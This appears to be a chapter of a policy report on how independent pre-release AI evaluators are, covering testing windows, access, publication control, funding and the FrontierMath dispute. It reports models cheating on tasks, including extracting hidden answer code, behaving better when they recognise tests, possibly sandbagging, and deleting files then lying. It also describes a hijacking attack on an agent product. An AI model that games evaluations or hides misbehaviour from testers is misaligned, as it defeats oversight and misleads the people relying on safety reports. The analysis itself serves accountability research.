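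This is Patton's worry about unused reports, and the office has responded by working more closely with staff. Country directors now help identify the main problems at the start of an evaluation of the Bank's work in their country, and the office times the report to inform the next country plan. It has also stopped including ratings and recommendations in these reports. Most of the country directors the panel interviewed approved.

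Managers would prefer an evaluation without a rating, so their approval is weak evidence that the change is an improvement. The change may help them learn, but it gives the Board less basis for holding them accountable. The panel concluded that accountability and learning need separate processes, and proposed that at least one major evaluation a year be mainly for learning. That seems better than softening every evaluation a little, and it would let the Board know in advance which reports to read as judgements.

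Part of the problem described in this complaint comes from rating rather than independence. Staff become guarded when they expect a grade that will reach the Board, and they would probably be just as guarded if a manager gave the grade.

### Why inside access can work here

The Bank's evaluators can read managers' files and attend their meetings without becoming their subordinates, mainly because the Board has power over both evaluators and managers. In 2009 the office could not have overruled the Bank's lawyer by itself. The head's single term, the separate budget and the deadline for publication all depend on the Board enforcing them. The office's control over its own staff's pay and promotion also matters, because an evaluator could otherwise lose a raise or promotion over a report that the Board had welcomed.

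Eckhard and colleagues found no clear effect of board control on UN reports, so the statistical case for it is weaker than this history suggests. Board control also depends on the board paying attention. The 2022 panel found that the Board's committee was overworked and that its chair and members changed every two years, so some issues raised by controversial evaluations were lost when a new committee took over. The panel's review was due after five years but began after six and a half.

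A company's directors might protect evaluators less reliably than the Bank's do. The governments that fund the Bank have reason to want to know whether its projects work, whereas a developer's directors may be counting on a model whose release a bad report would delay. A body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could still do part of the Board's job for evaluators inside a developer if it appointed them, controlled their funding and received their reports without management's edits.

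## Short tests before release

Organisations that test an AI model before its release lack the permanent position of the World Bank's evaluators. They usually get access to the model for a few days or weeks, under a confidentiality agreement. This arrangement began in early 2023, when OpenAI and Anthropic let ARC Evals test GPT-4 and Claude. ARC Evals was then a team within the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, and later became METR.

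ARC Evals could test several early versions of GPT-4, but it could not fine-tune them, or train them further on its own examples. It also never had access to the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving some problems. OpenAI released GPT-4 without waiting for ARC to test and fine-tune the final version, though it acknowledged in the system card that both were needed to judge the model's riskier abilities reliably.

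Some people still thought the pilots were audits. METR denied in *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role* that it had audited either model or provided meaningful oversight. Its agreements gave it no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it had found, and nobody formally expected its findings to affect the release.

For a while after the pilots, developers hardly used outside testers. In 2024, METR seemed to have had no special access since the first half of 2023, although many people in AI safety assumed it regularly saw new models before release. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists no assessments between the two pilots in March 2023 and GPT-4o in August 2024. The clearest exception was Google DeepMind, which let outside groups test Gemini 1.5 Pro.

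Outside tests have become much more common since then, but developers still do most of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal.

### How many days testers get

Published figures only partly support the testers who told Axios that they were getting less time to test. Most of the figures below come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which draws on system cards and testers' reports up to April 2026. The author used Claude for the research and spot-checked the results. Many developers never disclose how long testers had, so these figures may not be typical. The last row comes from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

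| Model | Release | Tester | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | Several outside groups | "A number of weeks" |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier version |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI's figure) or three weeks (METR's) |
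| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo | A week or less |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | SecureBio | 18 days from first access to final report |

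OpenAI gave METR more time in 2025 than in 2024, while Anthropic's testing windows shrank from about a week to three working days. The testers and the models differ from row to row, so this is only weak evidence of a trend at either company.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's rules, both suggest at least 20 working days for much of this work. Only the testing period for GPT-5 came close. METR received a first version on 10 July 2025, 20 working days before OpenAI released the model on 7 August, but METR had to deliver preliminary results on 1 August.

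Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the experiments it needed to take a long time to develop, and Anthropic disclosed this in the system card. Apollo had received one version of the model on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Declining to give a judgement is close to what the AEA asks of evaluators whose methods would mislead. But it put little pressure on Anthropic, which could release the model without Apollo's opinion, whereas a factory in Gujarat needed an audit to comply with the law.

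### What a short window misses

Suppose that Tern, the invented tester, gives Halden's new model long programming tasks. Once in every 1,000 runs, the model deletes a user's files and lies about it. The chance that one run goes well is 0.999, so if the runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs all go well is 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times:

- with 500 runs, 0.999⁵⁰⁰ is about 0.61, so Tern misses the behaviour 61% of the time
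- with 3,000 runs, 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05, so Tern misses it 5% of the time

If Tern can complete 150 runs a day, 500 runs take a little over three working days, roughly the window UK AISI had for Claude Opus 4.6. At the same rate, 3,000 runs take 20 working days, roughly the minimum in the European code.

A behaviour this rare still matters in a popular product. If Halden's customers start a million such tasks a week, about 1,000 of them will lose files. Tern could truthfully report that it never saw the behaviour in 500 runs, but that result only rules out, with 95% confidence, rates higher than about 1 in 170. A careless reader might take the report to mean that the model doesn't delete files.

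Tern could also do 3,000 runs in an afternoon if Halden let it run enough copies of the model at once. A cap on queries can therefore limit testing as much as a short window. OpenAI said in a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, that outside testers of its o3 model had caps, though higher ones than the public had.

Computing power can't replace all of the missing days, because people have to design the tasks, repair the broken ones and read what the model did. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue that with three weeks or less, testers usually can't design new methods, build custom software around the model or repeat failed tests. They often find only the obvious problems. If the model deletes files only when a task involves two users with conflicting instructions, and Tern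 has had no time to build such a task, increasing the number of runs from 500 to 3,000 won't reveal the problem.

The calculation also depends on the model behaving the same way in a test as in ordinary use. If it recognises half of Tern's tasks as tests and behaves well in those, the rate in testing falls to 1 in 2,000, and even a test of 3,000 runs has a 22% chance of missing the behaviour.

Developers have a reasonable argument against long testing windows. Supporting outside testers takes staff time and can delay a release. A model may also change a lot in 20 working days, so testers who start early may examine something quite different from the product, as ARC Evals did with GPT-4. With GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI gave SecureBio an early version and then updated versions 11 days later. This seems better than making testers choose between an early version and a few days with the final one.

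### Depth of access

Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, testers can send it requests and read its answers and sometimes its chain of thought. With grey-box access, they can also see some of its internal calculations and fine-tune it. With white-box access, they can examine and change almost everything.

Testers mostly get black-box access, meaning they can't see inside the model. The deepest access OpenAI reported for o3 was to a version without safety filters or training to refuse harmful requests. That version is useful for measuring dangerous abilities, but access to it is still black-box.

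Deeper access can make up for some missing time. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. If testers can see those probabilities, they can learn from one query, rather than thousands, that the model has a 0.1% chance of giving a forbidden one-word answer. This helps much less with long tasks such as Tern's, where the misbehaviour emerges over hundreds of steps. Charnock and colleagues add that testers typically need extra time to use deeper access well, so a developer can't simply offer access in place of time.

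The main objection is security. Outsiders have used those probabilities to work out parts of a model's design, and a leaked account of a safeguard's weaknesses would help attackers. Charnock and colleagues think developers could manage most of this risk with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, records of what each tester opened, and supervised reading rooms.

Testers also need to know which model they have. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, point out that a developer could submit a cautious version for testing and sell a more helpful one. They describe no case of this happening, but they suggest a simple way to rule it out. The developer would give every version an arbitrary identification number, which would let people check that the tested and released versions match without revealing anything about the design.

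The same paper discusses what testers need to keep from developers. A developer that records a tester's questions could train its next model on them, even by accident, which would make the test worthless. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it would avoid keeping testers' data if they asked, though this was not always technically possible before a release.

METR's test of GPT-5 shows what extra access can add. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of the model's reasoning exposed many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR also sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. Answering a checklist takes a developer very little effort, but METR could not verify most of the answers from outside and had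 to trust OpenAI on them.

By June 2026 METR had better access. For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final version, a version without safeguards, the model's raw reasoning and updated answers to a questionnaire. But it also had a harder problem, because the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic harness. In one task the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

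METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it treated the cheating. Counting attempts that involved cheating as failures gave about 11 hours, leaving them out gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. It still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it based that judgment partly on OpenAI's own benchmark scores and on the long-term trend.

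METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, because a company that catches and reports cheating would probably notice something worse. It would worry more if a later model seemed much better behaved, because that model might only have learned to hide its misbehavior. METR thinks a traditional test before release cannot determine whether it has, because testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. Its staff have since begun working inside Anthropic.

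### Who approves the report

OpenAI reviews testers' publications for confidentiality, which few people would object to, and for factual accuracy. The accuracy review gives OpenAI a chance to correct mistakes, but its contract terms also require testers to get its written approval to publish. If OpenAI and a tester disagree about whether a finding is accurate, OpenAI can withhold approval, a power that the World Bank's managers lack.

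Under the terms, OpenAI also treats each version of a model as non-public until it releases that version. A tester who examined an early, unreleased version therefore needs permission to describe how it behaved, even after the finished model is public. In one of the published excerpts, confidentiality ends after two years except for trade secrets, but by then several newer models will have replaced the one in the report. The excerpts are only illustrative, so some testers may have better terms.

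METR opened its reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and, seven months later, GPT-5.6 Sol by warning readers that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. It is reasonable for lawyers to check for trade secrets, but it is less clear why communications staff, who look after the company's reputation, should have to approve a safety finding.

In a footnote to the Sol report, METR describes an informal understanding that OpenAI was checking for secrets rather than approving conclusions about risk. METR made no changes to its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information, and METR tells readers not to treat the work as "robust formal oversight". Publication therefore depended on OpenAI's goodwill, which a company is least likely to extend when a finding would hurt it most.

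After the GPT-5 report, METR's Lucas Sato listed online what METR had removed from it: details of the assurance checklist, some longer passages of the model's reasoning, and context about the interim report METR had sent to OpenAI six days before the release. He said the cuts had not affected the conclusions. Any tester could include a list like this in its report.

Testers have even less control over a system card. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it shows testers its summaries of their work before publication, but has the final say over what the card contains.

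OpenAI's practice fits the general account in the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). The forum, an industry body whose members are frontier developers, describes three uses for outsiders: confirming the developer's own tests, trying different methods, and supplying expertise or staff that the developer lacks. It considers independent judgement a mark of good work, but says that developers choose when to bring testers in and how deeply to involve them, and should give them only the minimum information necessary.

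The forum also says a developer's own employees could do some of the work that uses different methods, if they are sufficiently separate from the team that ran the original tests. Scriven would have objected to this arrangement. The forum acknowledges that its members' practices differ and that no technical standards exist, so its report is better read as a description of what companies were doing in 2025 than as a set of rules.

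### Testers that developers do not pay

UK AISI and CAISI are part of government, so they don't need a developer's money, but they do need its permission to test its unreleased models. OpenAI's agreements with both institutes are voluntary, and without them neither could test an unreleased OpenAI model unless a law required the company to provide it.

The agreements have produced some of the best results of outside testing. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes an attack CAISI developed against ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI combined two newly discovered flaws in the product with a trick for hijacking the model. The attack worked about half the time and could have given an intruder control of the computer session. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

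UK AISI worked on OpenAI's biological safeguards from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August. It tried to get past a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI tried again. The two teams met roughly weekly. UK AISI could switch off individual safeguards and read the reasoning of the models that watched for misuse, and it submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. This is OpenAI's own account and a flattering one, but OpenAI concludes from the work that continuing collaboration can be more valuable than a single test before release, which doesn't favour its usual practice.

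The dispute over GPT-5.5 in April 2026 was about the last step of such a process. After UK AISI got past the model's safeguards against hacking, OpenAI changed them, but UK AISI could not properly test the final configuration before release. OpenAI replied that it had engaged other outside testers, who confirmed that the final version blocked all the serious attacks they had verified.

Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argued that the public had only OpenAI's word for this, and that a company should not decide for itself whether such a model is safe to release. It accepted that the new safeguards might well work. OpenAI probably did improve them, since it had good reason to fix a known flaw. But a developer's repairs can fail or cause new problems, and giving UK AISI a few more days would have been the easiest way to find out. As with GPT-4 three years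 earlier, the main outside test was of a version that differed from the one released.

UK AISI does publish alarming results. On 1 December 2026, two weeks after the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, it reported that this model and its predecessor had succeeded at UK AISI's hardest hacking test, which an earlier OpenAI model had always failed, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). This is some evidence of behavioural independence, though not the strongest kind, because a report that a model is extremely capable may impress customers as well as worry the public. A report that the company's safeguards had failed would be stronger evidence that UK AISI can publish what a developer dislikes, and it published such a report about GPT-5.5.

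Government testers can be independent of developers and still tell the public very little. Under a US executive order of June 2026, participating developers are asked to give the government certain models for up to 30 days before anyone else gets early access, which is longer than any precisely dated window in the table. The government uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models to include. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors. After a lawsuit, the government released 132 pages of records about the scheme. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed it only "very partly".

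### Whether developers act on the findings

Even a short test can lead a developer to change a model. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and sent OpenAI its first findings four days later. One finding was that, with separate filters switched off, the model refused only 2.1% of requests for help evading the checks DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders, whereas earlier models had refused them all. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so customers were not exposed, but the model's own refusals matter if someone gets past the filters.

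The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) tried to measure how often this happens. Stephen Casper, who also worked on the paper by Charnock and colleagues, and three co-authors collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They identified 1,120 separate findings about frontier models. Of these, 211 were unfavourable, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described something that developers' own safety policies would treat as a possible hazard.

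The researchers then identified 179 findings that met criteria for significant risk and looked for a public response to each. A response counted only if it was specific and in proportion to the risk, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and if the company documented it and explicitly connected it to the finding. They found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%.

The true rate of response to serious findings is probably higher than 14%, though nobody outside the companies can tell how much higher. A developer may fix a flaw quietly, either to avoid embarrassment or to avoid telling attackers where to look. It may also fix something for several reasons and credit nobody. Even OpenAI's change after SecureBio's interim report would not count if the only public account of it were SecureBio's.

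That uncertainty is a failure by the standards of programme evaluation. If AI developers published formal responses, as UN agencies and the World Bank require their managers to do, researchers could count them. The Belfer researchers reach a similar conclusion after comparing AI with food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend formal duties to respond, fix problems and let outsiders check the result. The researchers also found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

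The essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that tests like these shift the burden of proof away from companies. Outsiders have to show that a model is dangerous, often in a week or two, instead of the developer having to show that it is safe. The Belfer figures strengthen this argument, because outsiders often met that burden and still saw no public response. But without outside tests, developers would not have to prove anything either. They would just publish their own results, as they mostly did in 2024.

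### The eight questions

The answers differ somewhat between private testers, such as METR, Apollo and SecureBio, and the two government institutes.

| Question | Private testers | UK AISI and CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the evaluator? | The developer | The developer decides whether to work with them |
| Who pays? | The developer offers fees, free use or both; METR accepts only free use | Taxpayers |
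| Who sets the questions? | Mostly the tester, within the limits of its time and access | Mostly the institute, sometimes together with the developer |
| What access and time does the evaluator get? | Usually one to three weeks of black-box access, sometimes with raw reasoning and without safeguards | Often about a week, but sometimes months of joint work |
| Who controls publication? | The developer, for anything based on non-public information | The institutes publish some results themselves, but the public rarely sees the terms of access |
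| Who receives the findings and must respond? | The developer's staff, with no general duty to respond publicly | The developer's staff and the government, with no general duty on the developer to act |
| What other ties exist? | Former jobs at developers, hopes of future access, shared beliefs about AI risk | Former jobs at developers, and a government with its own aims for AI |
| What protects the evaluator after an unwelcome finding? | Its reputation and its work with other developers | A public budget, though it can still lose access |

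Outside testers have more freedom to set their own questions than one might expect. SecureBio took OpenAI's advice on how to get the most out of the model but kept control of its methods, and OpenAI describes much outside testing as open-ended. A tester with eight days will mostly run the tests it already has, so developers have less need to choose the questions than the officials in the British survey did.

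Shared beliefs have become a political problem for some testers. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported attacks on evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible and often worry about AI. Unlike hoping for another contract, worrying about AI would more likely make a tester too harsh than too lenient.

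A private tester that loses access can only wait and test the model once it is public. METR tested DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, two Chinese models, without their developer's involvement, and it didn't need anyone's approval to publish. If it had waited for the public release of a model like GPT-5.6 Sol, it would have had to work without the raw reasoning or the version without safeguards, and the public would already have been exposed to any danger it found.

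## FrontierMath and the funding of model testers

METR could test DeepSeek's public models without anyone's permission, but somebody still had to pay for the work. In 2024 Epoch AI wanted hundreds of original mathematics problems too hard for the best models of the day, and mathematicians charged roughly $300 to $1,000 for each. OpenAI, whose models Epoch was going to test, provided the money.

### How the funding became public

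FrontierMath is a benchmark, a fixed set of problems for scoring and comparing models. The investor Nat Friedman funded a pilot. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch then approached several possible funders, and OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, supplying technical expertise as well as money. OpenAI owns the problems and has the questions and solutions, except for 50 problems, for which it gets only the questions. Epoch may test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores. But Epoch needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else, and it also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement.

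Epoch asked for that permission before it announced FrontierMath in November 2024, but OpenAI did not give it until December. The first versions of Epoch's paper therefore did not mention OpenAI. On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that o3 had solved 25% of the problems. No earlier model had solved more than about 2%. Epoch updated its paper the same day to thank OpenAI for its support, but did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of the answers.

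Many of the mathematicians had not known who was funding the project. They had signed agreements to keep their problems secret and followed strict instructions, such as never discussing the problems by email. In January 2025, a contractor on the project complained in the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that most contributors had expected Epoch to keep the questions and answers entirely private.

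Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the source of the money or OpenAI's access to the data. He called this a mistake and said Epoch should have treated openness with contributors as non-negotiable. Epoch later acknowledged that the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. It had told a few of them this, without naming the company.

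### What OpenAI could do with the answers

Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Commenters urged him to get this in writing. One contributor doubted that a written promise would help much, since outsiders could hardly check whether OpenAI kept it and companies sometimes train on data without noticing.

OpenAI could also have benefited without training on the problems. If its researchers ran dozens of experimental models through FrontierMath and kept whichever changes raised the score, the final model would be partly fitted to the test. Other developers could not do this because they did not have the problems. Nat McAleese of OpenAI denied that the company had used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 in any way. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought the score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it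 until it had tested the model on problems OpenAI had not seen.

Private access has caused similar problems elsewhere. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites Meta, which privately tested 27 versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, before releasing Llama 4. In simulations by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 versions raised the expected best score by about 50 points. Luck usually inflates the best of 20 noisy scores, as with the publisher's one good trial out of four.

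Epoch's remedy was a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. Besiroglu first wrote as though this set already existed, but Glazer said Epoch was still developing it, so it could not have served as a check when OpenAI announced o3's score.

Fifty problems is also a small sample. Suppose the 250 problems whose answers OpenAI holds are as hard as the other 50, and a model can solve a quarter of each set. By chance alone, its two scores could differ by up to 13 percentage points (the 95% range). The smaller set would probably expose a model that had memorised the answers, but it would often miss a boost of five or ten points from repeated use of the benchmark during development.

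### How the AEA would judge it

The AEA's principles don't bind Epoch, which builds benchmarks rather than evaluating programmes. But the 2018 version, current at the time, required evaluators to disclose all sources of funding, and Epoch's first paper did not do this. The 1994 version's exception for a "compelling reason" would probably not have excused Epoch, since it had itself agreed to the secrecy. A funder whose models will be tested on the benchmark must also count as "relevant" under the looser 2025 wording.

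The clause on conflicts of interest fits this case less well, because an evaluator can satisfy it by telling her client, and here the client was the source of the conflict. The people who needed to know about the conflict were the mathematicians, some of whom might have refused the work, and everyone who later compared o3's score with other models' scores.

Applying the Joint Committee's standard on formal agreements would have revealed a different failing. Epoch had a written contract that restricted what it could disclose, but only a spoken promise about how OpenAI could use the problems.

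### What Epoch changed

Epoch promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose both publicly. *Funders*, Epoch AI's list of supporters and clients, now includes two more OpenAI projects from 2026: an audit of FrontierMath's data, and a verifier for a related set of open problems. It also lists Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic as past or present partners. Epoch doesn't give the value of any of these engagements, and its list may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000.

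Epoch has pledged to disclose sponsors and data access. This is a more useful reform than asking, before it takes on a partner, whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish. Asking that would not have prevented the FrontierMath trouble, because Epoch was already free to publish any score it liked.

Epoch also holds semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio, because it expects them to gain value in the scenarios where its work matters most. This is a sensible hedge for a nonprofit, but it gives Epoch a small financial interest in the success of an industry it measures.

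### The wider funding record

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), identifies which organisation carried out each of the 519 evaluations its researchers found in system cards, and who funded that organisation. Outside organisations carried out only about 166 of the evaluations. The same few appeared in different developers' system cards, and in some cases the developers helped to fund them.

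A few foundations, companies and governments also appeared repeatedly among the funders. Funding was significantly more concentrated than it would have been if distributed among the testers at random. This is a weak comparison, since nobody expects funders to choose at random, and a foundation worried about AI will naturally support several organisations that test it. Still, the finding shows that testers who seem independent of one another may depend on the same donor.

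The map includes only what evaluators and funders disclose. In November 2024, for example, public records did not show that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath. The map also omits tests that a developer never cites, and a simple count gives a quick benchmark run the same weight as a month of attacks on a safeguard. Some cases are hard to classify. When OpenAI ran o3 on FrontierMath, it was testing its own model on problems that an outside organization had written and OpenAI had paid for.

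### Three policies on money

METR, Transluce and Apollo Research have each published rules on what they will accept.

| | METR | Transluce | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees from developers | None accepted | Allowed if disclosed; none so far | Generally asks for a fair market fee, never tied to the result |
| Free model use or computing | Accepts significant free tokens | Allowed, with disclosure in the research that uses it | Published norms don't mention it |
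| Gifts linked to developers | None from employees of frontier AI companies | Allowed; publishes the yearly share | No grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to |
| Staff with a financial stake | Mitigates conflicts where possible and discloses the rest | Excludes anyone with a significant stake from evaluating that developer | Excludes anyone with a stake from that evaluation |

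METR has tightened its rules on donations from employees of AI laboratories. Its founder, writing as elizabethbarnes, once said that METR would consider such donations as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR now refuses any donation made by laboratory employees or at their direction.

Transluce would have lost a large part of its income under that rule. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, donations from Anthropic employees made up 32% of its 2025 revenue and donations from OpenAI employees another 6%, all without conditions. Many of these donors presumably own shares in their employer. Transluce deserves credit for publishing these figures, which is more than the AEA requires. But it counts donors as employees only if they worked for the developer when they gave, so the figures would leave out a donor who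 had recently resigned and still held a large number of shares.

Apollo Research argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators deserve fair pay, as in larger and older industries. This view is reasonable, since nearly all programme evaluators work for fees, and a tester that charges the full cost of its work doesn't need a donor for every project. But it still has to find its next client, which is how the invented tester Tern gained $550,000 by softening a report.

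### Testers with something else to sell

Apollo also sells software for monitoring AI agents. Its published norms cover evaluation contracts, grants and investments, but not this product. If a developer bought the software, Apollo would be testing its own customer and would have an incentive to be lenient. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators working inside a developer should have no other "significant commercial business" with it. If only other companies bought the software, Apollo would instead have an incentive to find problems, because reports that agents scheme against their users help to sell monitoring software.

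Goodfire has a similar problem because it sells an interpretability platform. A company like this can easily come to believe that its kind of tool will fix a model's faults, and the developer it is assessing may also be a promising customer. This matters even if both companies are sincere. But their products probably also make them better testers, because they use the methods every day.

Goodfire's funding poses a separate problem. Bak-Coleman points out that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025 and that OpenAI chose Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds its shares, one of OpenAI's competitors owns part of its assessor. Under the forum's AEF-1 rules, Goodfire would have to disclose the stake, but the stake alone would not disqualify it. The public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

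American heart specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that write their treatment guidelines. A tie to a company counts if that company makes a competing product, and a panel member with such a tie may discuss the affected recommendations but not vote on them. Goodfire could similarly supply its technical findings and leave the overall judgement of OpenAI's safety to an assessor without the tie.

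### Access as payment in kind

A tester that refuses fees, as METR does, still needs access to a company's models. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) notes that the company controls the terms whether it pays an evaluator or invites one in without pay. OpenAI, for example, pays Transluce nothing for its current pilot but covers its computing costs and provides devices and a workspace.

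Suppose that Tern turns down Halden's $400,000 fee and relies instead on donations of $3 million a year. Donors give $1 million of this because Tern can examine Halden's models before release. If Tern lost access, it would lose that $1 million a year and the free use worth $250,000. Suppose also that a candid report makes losing access 40 percentage points more likely. A candid report then has an expected cost of 0.4 × $1.25 million, or $500,000 a year, which is more than the fee Tern refused.

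These figures are invented, and the donors might behave quite differently. Some would give more to a tester that had lost access for telling the truth, while others would conclude that it could no longer do the work they were paying for. A tester could reduce the risk by asking its largest donors, before any dispute, to commit to several years of funding even if a developer cuts off its access.

### What donors may want

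In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) makes the most sweeping criticism of donor funding. He argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, that these charities set up organisations that call themselves independent evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators depended on a charity called "Carboniferous Giving". He also quotes METR's own test for a conflict of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would have materially less trust in the assessment.

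The oil comparison is partly unfair. Many donors fund AI testers because they fear the technology, while few oil investors fund research hoping it will show that oil is dangerous. A donor with shares in Anthropic would also struggle to get a lenient report from METR, because he would have to influence the charity, then METR's managers, then the people reading the transcripts. But the criticism is also about whether the public can trust the arrangement, and by METR's own test, some reasonable outsiders would trust it less. Testers could address much of this objection by asking large donors to disclose their stakes in AI companies and publishing the answers.

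Relying on a single donor is a more ordinary danger. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, gave about $48 million of the roughly $50 million in donations for which Epoch publishes amounts. Epoch is therefore well protected if it angers a developer, but hardly protected if Coefficient Giving changes its mind about funding it.

Such support can vary sharply from year to year. Redwood Research reported $10 million in revenue in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article based on Redwood's tax filings. Redwood kept working by spending its savings. The figures may exaggerate the drop in support, since charities sometimes record a whole multi-year grant in the year they receive it. An organisation living on its savings would still find a developer an attractive client.

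### Pooled funds and intermediaries

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, on the grounds that philanthropy is too unpredictable and too small. Under the reforms in Gujarat, auditors were also paid from a central fund.

A pool makes it much harder for one developer to punish one tester. If five developers each paid in $4 million a year and Tern received $2 million of the total, Halden's withdrawal after a harsh report would shrink the fund by a fifth. Tern would lose $400,000 if the fund cut every grant equally. But a tester that had flattered Halden would also lose a fifth of its grant, so flattery would bring no financial advantage.

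The developers could still weaken this arrangement by acting together. If they appointed the fund's managers, testers would learn which findings the whole industry disliked. A compulsory levy run by managers the developers did not choose would be much safer than voluntary contributions. It would also need a rule on access, since Halden could pay its levy and still refuse to let Tern see the model.

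With an intermediary, the money can come from outside the industry. Founders Pledge, which directs donors' money to charities, has funded FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, and given Apart Research $200,000. Both grants pay for tests of whether AI models manipulate people, for use by the European Union's AI Office. The developer has no say in the funding or in how the regulator uses the results. This keeps the developer more separate from the testing than any other arrangement here, but it leaves a public regulator relying on charity for work it needs to enforce the law. Donors also choose which risks to fund tests for, so a risk that interests none of them may go untested.

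Governments could instead pay for tests directly. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, an Oxford policy paper, distinguishes four kinds of test developer: a government alone, a government working with contractors, an outside organisation funded by a grant, and an AI company. FrontierMath doesn't fit neatly into any of these, because an AI company commissioned it from an outside organisation. With a grant, Epoch would have owned its problems and been free to decide who saw them.

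### The eight questions

| Question | FrontierMath |
|---|---|
| Who selects the evaluator? | Epoch approached several funders, and OpenAI commissioned it |
| Who pays? | OpenAI, after a pilot funded by Nat Friedman |
| Who sets the questions? | Epoch and its mathematicians, with technical expertise from OpenAI, which owns the problems |
| What access and time does the evaluator get? | Epoch may test any model it can use, with no published deadline; OpenAI has all the questions and all but 50 of the solutions |
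| Who controls publication? | Epoch controls the scores; OpenAI controls the sharing of problems, and at first controlled disclosure of its own role |
| Who receives the findings and must respond? | The public; nobody has to respond |
| What other ties exist? | Later commissions from OpenAI, work with its competitors, and AI stocks |
| What protects the evaluator after an unwelcome finding? | Large donations and several other clients, but no guarantee of further work from OpenAI |

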